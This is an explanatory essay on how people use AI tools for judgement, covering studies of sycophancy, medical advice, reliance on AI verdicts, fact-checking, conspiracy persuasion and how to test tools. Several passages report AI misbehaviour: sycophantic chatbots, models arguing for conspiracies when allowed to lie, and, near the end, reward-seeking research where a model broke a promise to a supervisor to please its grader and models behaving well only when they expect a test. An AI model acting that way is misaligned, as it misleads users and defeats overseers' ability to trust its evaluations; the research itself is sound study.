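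Users of the version with memory and of the version without personal information also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but users of the questionnaire version did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more like a person and so replaces people more easily. The study had no group without AI, so it isn't certain that the conversations caused the decline. If they did, that would be a serious problem for a coach meant to remember its user for years. The woman might stop asking her sister, who knows things about her that the coach doesn't.

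### Medical decisions with and without the user

In medicine, researchers can compare advice with a right answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used what they normally would at home, mostly internet search.

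When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and significantly worse at naming conditions.

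In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user left out information at the start, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

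In even more cases, the model suggested a correct condition but the user left it out of the final answer. The models named about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were relevant. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. A briefing that lists options without helping the user choose between them therefore leaves the user with the hardest part.

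Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has much more impressive results, but no ordinary user was involved. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it started from a patient's first complaint, then chose questions and tests until it reached a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it was right on 83.2% of 304 very difficult cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases it scored 80.3%, compared with the physicians' 46.8%. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* adds that specialists, who usually handle the difficult cases, did not take part. It also reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, scored 78.9% on the difficult cases, so most of the system's accuracy there came from the underlying model.

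The two studies are compatible because MAI-DxO generates its own questions and gets accurate answers from a simulated case, while Bean's participants had to decide for themselves what to mention. One lesson is that a tool should lead the questioning, as a doctor does. But success with simulated patients is a poor guide to success with real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with AI-simulated users, the models did better, and the results correlated only weakly with those from the human participants.

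The models in Bean's trial are also old by now. Newer ones may ask better questions, but that would not necessarily help people choose among the answers. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside normal care, while researchers compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Testing a current model with members of the public at home would be closer to how most people use chatbots.

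### When advice takes the user's side

Unlike Bean's participants, who wanted the right answer, someone who has just quarrelled with her manager may want to hear that she was right, and a chatbot may tell her so. The tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

Experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic AI with a less agreeable one. People who discussed a personal conflict with the sycophantic version became less willing to try to resolve it. One likely reason is that its replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Participants still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The effect was not limited to vulnerable people or those who knew little about technology.

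This could change the woman's decision about the job. A sycophantic coach might agree that her manager is impossible, and she might accept the offer to get away from a quarrel that an apology on Thursday would have ended. She would give the coach a high rating, and a company that trained its model on such ratings would make it more sycophantic.

Evidence from real conversations supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI could weaken users' judgement. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, or passed firm moral verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account. In others, it wrote personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were much more common in conversations about relationships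 and lifestyle. The problem grew over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm.

A rate below one in a thousand is low, but chatbots have more than a billion users. Even a rate of one in ten thousand would mean 100,000 cases in every billion conversations. But Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm, and researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what the user did next or whether she later regretted it.

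Luettgau and colleagues found that people were no more likely overall to follow advice from more sycophantic conversations, although flattery was associated with following advice more often. The flattery result was exploratory, and people who invite flattery may also be more likely to take advice.

### Paternalism and whose goals count

A tool that resists sycophancy sometimes has to disagree with its user, and some people will find this paternalistic. Software made by a stranger might tell an adult that she is too upset to send an email, but she has the right to send it even if that is a mistake. Forethought recognises the problem and suggests presenting guardian angels as a way of "catching silly mistakes". That might make them more popular, but it doesn't answer the objection.

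A better answer is that users set the goals. If the woman decides on Monday that she won't answer job offers after 10 pm, a reminder on Wednesday night applies her own rule. She can still send the email or switch the tool off. This answer is strong when the rule is explicit and the tool only delays an action or asks about it.

AI help with personal decisions gets weaker when the tool infers a user's goals from her behaviour. Suppose she wants to quit her job on Wednesday night, but on Monday she wanted to think it over. A tool that always favours what she wanted when she was calmer assumes that people judge best when calm, but sometimes people need anger to leave a bad job. Goals also change, so a tool that relies on last year's psychological profile may keep reminding her of an ambition she has dropped. She should be able to see and correct the tool's assumptions about her.

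The reply fails when someone else chooses the goals. The ADM+S Centre's *Why an AI health coach won't solve the world's chronic disease problems* discusses Vitality, a company that makes behaviour-change platforms for insurers and aims to improve both customers' well-being and its own profits. The article also describes a hypothetical AI health coach that reports to insurers when people ignore its recommendations. Someone who can lose money by ignoring the coach has not really chosen the goals, even if she ticked a box to accept them.

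Leaving everything to the user also has a drawback, because some decisions that people fully endorse are bad for others. Forethought accepts this but thinks it is generally better if people make decisions that are better by their own standards. Yet its guardian angel would also flag unkind messages, though kindness may not be one of the user's goals. The maker should tell users that these flags reflect its own standards.

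## How people respond to AI verdicts and advice

A judgement tool helps only if people use its answers well. They can go wrong through over-reliance, which means accepting the tool's wrong answers, or through under-reliance, which means rejecting its right ones. For yes/no questions, a simple model shows how much these mistakes cost:

team accuracy = (tool's accuracy × share of right answers accepted) + (tool's error rate × share of wrong answers rejected)

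Suppose a claim checker is right 85% of the time, and its user accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 30% of its wrong ones. In 100 claims, the user rejects an average of 8.5 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones. The user's final verdicts are therefore right 81% of the time (85 − 8.5 + 4.5), which is four percentage points worse than the tool alone.

To find out how careful she would have to be, let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *A* the share of right answers she accepts and *R* the share of wrong answers she rejects. The team beats the tool when *aA* + (1 − *a*)*R* > *a*, which means

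*R* > *a*(1 − *A*) / (1 − *a*)

With these figures, she has to reject more than 0.85 × 0.10 / 0.15, or about 57%, of the wrong answers, almost twice the share she rejects now. The table shows how this threshold changes with the tool's accuracy.

| Tool's accuracy | Rejection rate needed if she accepts 90% of right answers | Rejection rate needed if she accepts 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23% | 12% |
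| 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 85% | 57% | 28% |
| 90% | 90% | 45% |
| 95% | Impossible | 95% |

The more accurate an AI tool is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers. If the tool is right 95% of the time and a user rejects one in ten of its right answers, the results will be worse than the tool's alone, even if the user catches every mistake.

The model overstates people's accuracy when there are more than two options, because it assumes that anyone who rejects a wrong answer picks the right one. It also treats the tool's accuracy as fixed, but in the medical trial described earlier, the chatbots did worse when users left out symptoms. It is sometimes more useful to compare a user's accuracy with the tool to their accuracy without it, rather than to the tool's accuracy alone. If a user would be right only 70% of the time without help, 81% is a large improvement.

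### How much advice people take

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements about subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines, to measure how people respond when AI contradicts them. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people kept their own answer 80% of the time.

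So people mostly stuck to their own view, whether or not it was right. If they also kept every answer that matched the AI's, these figures imply that they accepted about 82% of the AI's right answers and rejected about 45% of its wrong ones. The model then gives an accuracy of 73–74%, which is better than the roughly 69% people would have reached alone. To match the AI's accuracy, they would have needed to reject about 60% of its wrong answers.

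People are similarly cautious with numerical advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, then revised it after seeing advice. On average, they moved 41% of the way towards a personal AI's number and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. Their forecasts became more accurate, but moving only part of the way loses much of the benefit of good advice. If someone's first guess is 20 units too high and the advice is 5 units too high, moving 41% of the way leaves an error of about 14 units instead of 5.

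### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A person made the final decision in nearly all of them. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

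The benefit of combining people with AI depended largely on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. This hypothesis is plausible, since it takes some knowledge of birds to notice that the AI has misidentified one.

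Few of those experiments used generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an analysis in *AutoAnalysis* covering 420 papers, all about generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But the result closely matches the older one, although the two analyses share almost no studies.

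These averages are less discouraging than they look, because people often don't know in advance whether they or the AI will do better. A newsroom that has never tested its staff against a claim checker might reasonably use both rather than rely on one. Once it knows that the tool is far better, it has little reason to let staff overrule the tool on routine claims.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models and 346 managers which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more money. Three investors with business degrees also ranked the projects. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best human. Combined human and AI forecasts were no more accurate than the best model's.

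When a formula combines the answers of people and AI, nobody has to decide when to trust the AI. This works best when people and AI make different mistakes and neither is much more accurate than the other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment by Abels and Lenaerts with groups of 2 to 16 members, in which mixed groups beat both all-human and all-AI groups. The AI models were individually more accurate, but the people were more varied. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), people and AI traded in markets on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. The mixed market had the lowest error in one field, but markets with only human traders did best in others.

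### Forecasting with an assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from November 2023 in which 991 people forecast six numbers, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble at the end of the year. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a much weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

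Errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant than in the control group and 28% smaller with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance, and it depended heavily on a question about Bitcoin. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

Surprisingly, the biased assistant still helped. When the researchers asked it directly how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, its forecast was 471% too high. Participants may have ignored its worst numbers and used it for background, or even a poor estimate may have kept them from guessing wildly about unfamiliar quantities. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

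The trial shows that ordinary people forecast better with a capable model than with a weak one, but not whether they improved on the model's own forecasts. That matters more now that the best systems are about as accurate as superforecasters.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot that used questions from the prediction market Polymarket. After the pilot, Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they had used it. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

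| Who made the forecast | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The people who used AI to check their guesses scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. According to Ming, they used the model to confirm what they already thought. The nine who did best used it for data and thought for themselves about what could make the forecast wrong. They also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from other people's points of view.

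With nine people in a group, these results are only suggestive. People chose how they worked, so the successful ones might have forecast well anyway. The pilot therefore doesn't show that teaching people to argue with a chatbot would make them better forecasters.

### Verdicts on headlines

An AI fact-check can change what people believe even if they make no decision based on it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw human fact-checks. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones they believe.

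Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, while ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, a change small enough to be chance. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called four of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. People's belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and their belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure.

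A newer study had better results with a better checker. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) gave 705 Americans chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1, could search the web and had to cite sources. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the experiment. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation.

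| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, labelled true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, labelled false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, labelled false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, labelled true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered people's trust as much as a right one raised it, so the benefit of checking depends almost entirely on how often the tool is right. Based on the first experiment's figures, checking true headlines raises average trust in them only if more than about 51% of the tool's verdicts are right, excluding cases where it can't decide. These chatbots easily exceeded that threshold, but the older ChatGPT fell below it because it gave more wrong verdicts than right ones.

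This is over-reliance, but the datasets Berger and colleagues combined mostly showed under-reliance. One likely reason for the difference is that people start with firmer views on some questions than on others. A dermatologist looking at a mole has a trained opinion to defend, while someone reading an unfamiliar headline may have only a vague impression, which a chatbot's answer with three citations can easily replace.

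### Arguments about conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments. These are very large effects for attempts to correct misinformation. Conspiracy beliefs should also be hard to change, because believers have opinions to defend and many distrust official sources.

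In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the procedure with 2,193 people to find out why it works. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model summarised the belief in a sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The participant then talked with another AI, which argued against the theory, and rated the sentence again.

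With GPT-4, average belief in the theory fell by 10.9 points. With GPT-5.2, it fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with 1.4 points in a control group that chatted about something else. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, so most people became less certain without giving up the theory.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time. They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or cut the AI's replies to half their length. None of these changes made a detectable difference, although the tests could have missed a loss of up to about half the effect. The effect was clearly weaker only when the AI had to persuade people without facts or reasoned arguments, in which case belief fell by just 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the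 effect of a full conversation, so a tool might achieve much of the effect with one well-researched reply.

The same method can spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told an AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. Participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the AI that argued against the theory.

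Three findings are more encouraging:

- A later conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below where it had started.
- When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote the theories fell by almost two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them barely changed.
- GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them instead. However, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

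The remaining 4.6 points are a problem for claim-by-claim checking. Most of the AI's statements supporting the theories were accurate, even when it was free to lie. It could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, so a fact-checker who looked at each sentence separately would find little to correct.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found a related trade-off in politics, where more persuasive models were less accurate. If people are persuaded by a large amount of apparent evidence, then training a model only to persuade rewards it for making more claims, including doubtful ones.

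### Why the belief studies disagree

Similar AI systems seem to weaken people's understanding of the news in one study and correct stubborn errors in another, partly because the models differed in accuracy. ChatGPT 3.5 had no access to current news and often answered that it couldn't tell, whereas the debunking systems dealt with well-known theories with a great deal of existing evidence.

The choice of claims also affects what a study can show. In the study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, an automated check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so an AI that made people doubt everything would look like a success. DeVerna and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false headlines, a test that such an AI would fail. Some reassuring evidence comes from the 2024 experiments, in which some participants named real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. Costello,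 Pennycook and Rand reported that the AI did not talk them out of these beliefs.

The developer's instructions to the AI matter just as much. People responded to arguments that looked like evidence, and they couldn't easily check during a conversation whether the evidence was real. A persuasive tool therefore makes people better informed only if something other than its users' judgement keeps it accurate.

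### Party loyalty

People tend to choose AI fact-checkers that match their politics. In the second experiment by He and colleagues, participants chose between a chatbot that relied on left-leaning news outlets and one that relied on right-leaning outlets. About 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one, and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. This fits the pattern on X, where Republicans are more likely to ask Grok and Democrats to ask Perplexity.

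Once people were talking to a chatbot, its politics made little difference. In the first experiment, where everyone used both chatbots, trust in false headlines fell about equally whichever chatbot checked them. The chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines that were unwelcome to the participant's side. Trust in these rose less when the participant saw the chatbot as politically distant.

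People's response to an AI fact-check can depend on which AI they think wrote it. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) finds that an AI changes fewer minds if people think it is politically biased.

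AI fact-checks can also work better than human ones on people who distrust human fact-checkers. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) found that AI fact-checks could do more than traditional ones to stop Republicans from sharing false posts by other Republicans. This advantage may not last if voters come to associate each chatbot with a party.

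In the study by He and colleagues, choosing a like-minded chatbot as a fact-checker did limited harm because both chatbots were fairly accurate and had to consult fact-checking sites where possible. The right-leaning chatbot labelled 80–86% of true headlines correctly, and the left-leaning one 88–91%. If companies dropped such requirements to compete for partisan users, the accuracy gap between them could become much wider.

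### Showing confidence and giving explanations

If people can't tell a tool's right answers from its wrong ones, an obvious remedy is to show its confidence in each answer. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions and marks 75 of its answers as confident. It gets 69 of those right and 16 of the other 25, for a total of 85. A user who accepts the confident answers and works out the other 25 herself will get 88 right if she is 76% accurate on those 25, but only 82 if she is 52% accurate. The labels help her choose which questions to take over, but doing so improves the total only if she is more accurate than the tool on those questions. Questions that are hard for the tool may well be hard for her too.

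This may be why the average benefit is so small. Across the 106 older experiments, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Confidence labels are easy to display, but they help only if they are well calibrated. When a tool shows high confidence in a wrong answer, users have a reason to stop checking.

Explanations made no significant difference in the older experiments either. In the newer ones that *AutoAnalysis* covers, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. The researchers warn that the explanations may not have caused this, since experiments that included them could differ in other ways. Current models write much better explanations than the systems of 2020 did.

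Better explanations don't necessarily help people catch more mistakes. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, expert dermatologists did no better when the AI explained its diagnosis than when it gave only the diagnosis. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that a fluent explanation can persuade people of a false answer as easily as a true one. Explanations also take time to read. They are probably most useful when they contain something the user can check quickly, such as a link to the original photograph.

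### Making people answer first

Another remedy is to keep people's judgements independent of the AI. Berger and colleagues propose a method in which a person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

If each person has accuracy *h*, the AI has accuracy *a*, and their errors are independent, the method is right with probability

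*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the AI is wrong, and where only the first person is wrong. With an 85% accurate AI and people who are right 75% of the time, the method is right 88% of the time. It beats this AI only if people are right more than about 70% of the time on their own. With a 95% accurate AI, that threshold rises to about 81%.

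Berger and colleagues tested the method on their ten datasets by combining answers that people had already given without AI. In all ten, the method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 points on average. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and did worse in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, where people alone did hardly better than chance.

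The method needs a second person's judgement in 22% to 49% of cases. At the average rate of disagreement, about a third, 1,000 cases need about 330 extra judgements and produce about 45 more right answers, or roughly seven judgements per extra right answer. That may be a small effort for a cancer diagnosis, but it is a large one for a social media post. When the AI is wrong, the method also does about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person often makes the same mistake. Hospitals that fear rare AI errors more than common human ones might not want it.

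Someone who reads the news alone has no second person to ask, but she could write down her own answer before looking at the AI's to see where the two differ. Judging by the 34% figure, though, she would usually keep her own answer, even when the AI was right.

A stricter version withholds the AI's answer. Ming gave 30 people an assistant that only asked questions. Those who would probably have copied an answer scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI, while similar people with ordinary assistants scored 0.104. A larger share reasoned well with the AI (30% compared with 21%), though the groups were small. Users hated the question-only assistant, rating it about 1 or 2 out of 10. In BIT's experiment on personal decisions, too, a chatbot that asked questions often helped less than one that gave advice.

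Dividing up the work may be more promising. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. For instance, a tool could find every earlier copy of a video while a journalist phones the person who filmed it instead of second-guessing the tool's search. This evidence is also only a correlation, and dividing the work requires knowing which parts each side does better.

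### Unthinking acceptance and lost skill

Accepting an answer without much thought can be sensible. In the model at the start of this section, a user who accepted everything would be right 85% of the time, four percentage points more often than the user who tried to check. The danger is that she accepts answers just as readily when the tool is unreliable, or when she could easily have spotted the mistake.

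Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and careful thought. They studied it in three experiments with 1,372 people, using a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people quickly answer that the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10.

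The test suits this purpose because most adults can find the right answer if they stop to think, so someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI has usually failed to check it rather than lacked the knowledge. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave regard AI as a third system of thinking, as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation. Short puzzles can't establish a claim that broad. People may pay little attention to a puzzle in an online study and still check advice about their savings. The experiments also can't show whether people who rely on AI today will reason less well next year.

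Most other evidence on skill is indirect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) finds that talking to an AI about news items corrected people's beliefs about them but did not lastingly improve their ability to spot false news. BIT found that the benefit of its chatbots disappeared once people had to solve similar problems alone. In both cases, people failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. Ming also recorded brain activity in seven volunteers and found about 43% less of one signal in those who copied the AI's answers. The sample is tiny, and scientists dispute whether that signal measures mental effort.

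Losing skill would matter even if the tools were excellent, because most of the remedies depend on people who can judge for themselves. With an AI that is 85% accurate, the method with a second person is 88% accurate when people's own accuracy is 75%. If relying on AI lowered people's accuracy to 65%, the method's accuracy would fall to 81%, which is worse than using the AI alone. Nobody could then reliably catch the AI's mistakes.

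Finding out whether using AI tools erodes people's own skills would take a trial lasting months. Researchers could test fact-checkers or forecasters without AI, give a random half of them a tool for a year, and then test everyone without it again. They would also need to measure how quickly any lost skill came back with practice, since needing a week to recover a skill is a much smaller problem than never having learned it.

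## How to test whether a tool deserves trust

People miss too many of a tool's mistakes to be the main protection against them, so someone has to test how good the tool is before the public depends on it. Testing is much easier for some tasks than for others. The table ranks five kinds of task from easiest to hardest to score.

| Task | What a tester can compare the answer with | Main difficulty |
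|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that have resolved | What happened | The tester has to wait, and many important questions never resolve clearly |
| Factual claims | Documents, data, original footage | The evidence may be missing or wrong |
| Disputed claims | Whatever experts from opposing camps agree on | They may agree on little, or share a mistake |
| Advice | Later approval, or a randomised trial | Luck affects the results, which take months |
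| Conceptual questions, such as whether an AI system is conscious | Expert opinion of the argument | A satisfying argument can be wrong |

A question about 2050 has a definite right answer, but until then forecasts are almost as hard to score as answers to conceptual questions. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests using questions that resolve within a year to study how to answer the harder ones. Researchers could find out, for example, whether arguments from analogy tend to make forecasts better or worse, and apply the lesson to forecasts they can't check. He wants lessons that people can understand, because nobody could judge whether a 100,000-word prompt that happens to work on short-term questions would also work on long-term ones. The approach still assumes that methods that work over months also work over decades.

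### How a tool drifts from the truth

Suppose a developer tests two new versions of a tool every month and keeps the one that scores better. The first is always two percentage points more accurate than the current tool and one point more popular with test users. The second is always one point less accurate but three points more popular. If the tool makes short-term forecasts, the developer can measure accuracy and keeps the first version. But if it answers conceptual questions, the developer can measure only popularity, and so keeps the second. After ten months, a conceptual tool that started at 80% accuracy has fallen to 70%, but the developer sees only that its approval rating has risen by 30 points.

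This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Forethought worries most about very important decisions where people never find out whether they chose well. If people relied on a subtly wrong theory of consciousness, they might hand the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are.

### When one AI grades another

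Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers often use an AI system instead. This works badly when the grader and the tool make the same mistakes. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the grader never rejects a right answer. A grader that catches 90 of the 100 errors would put the tool's accuracy at 91%, close to the true 90%. But a grader that runs on a similar model might share 60 of those errors and miss them. If it caught 90% of the other 40, it would find only 36 errors and put the accuracy at 96.4%. Training the tool on these grades would then reinforce the 60 shared errors.

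Forethought asks how to make such errors shrink from one generation of AI to the next. In a simple model, each generation inherits a share *s* of the previous one's error rate and adds *d* percentage points of new errors. If *s* = 0.6 and *d* = 4, the error rate settles at 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10%. If *s* = 1, with *d* still at 4, it rises by four points every generation. Independent checks help by lowering *s*.

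Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, introduced a rotating panel of AI judges for its test of professional work. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three are wrong about the same answers, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

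People can also recheck a random sample of the answers that the AI grader passed. In the example, 64 of the 964 passed answers were wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about 13 errors. Those errors would be enough to show that the reported accuracy is too high, and checking the sample takes a fifth of the work of grading everything by hand.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a grader, usually automated, scores a model's output and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer wants the model to learn the task, but it may learn to produce whatever the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart because they normally lead to the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by creating a conflict:

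1. They generated realistic documents, such as articles and memos, in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies a programming task that required a tool the model had to promise a supervisor not to use.
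4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In separate tests on programming style, the model also followed the grader's preference more often as training went on, while its choices among users, company leaders and a fictional EU law changed much less.

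These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product that OpenAI sold. The documents may also have had side effects, since both sets made the earlier version break fewer promises than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general. The experiment still shows that training can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it has learned about its grader.

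A good score on an honesty test is weaker evidence if the model may behave well only where it expects a grade. Retraining it on its failures might just teach it which situations are graded. Models can also recognise a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 treated a choice between a grader and a user as a test and took the user's side. Tests of a judgement tool should therefore look like ordinary use, and testers could mix some test questions in with real ones.

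The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports a similar problem in a commercial model. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. His impression comes from using the model and reading other people's reactions, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

### Swapping the party or the company

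A swap test changes one detail that shouldn't affect the answer. A tester might ask a claim checker whether a minister misled the public by saying unemployment had "halved" when it fell from 8% to 5%. The tester would ask twice, changing only the minister's party. To look for bias towards the tool's maker, the tester could describe the same data leak twice, once at OpenAI and once at Google.

Suppose the tester runs 400 such pairs. The tool gives both parties the same verdict in 340, is harsher on Party A in 42 and is harsher on Party B in 18. If the tool were unbiased, the 60 differences would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about three times in 1,000. The tool is harsher on Party A in 24 more pairs than it is on Party B, or 6% of all pairs. The other 36 differences could be random, and the tester can check whether they are by asking identical questions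 twice.

A party's name can be legitimate evidence about whether it will keep a promise, because parties have different records. A tool that gives different answers for two parties may be reflecting those records. Swapping names works best on questions where the name is irrelevant, such as whether "halved" is a fair description.

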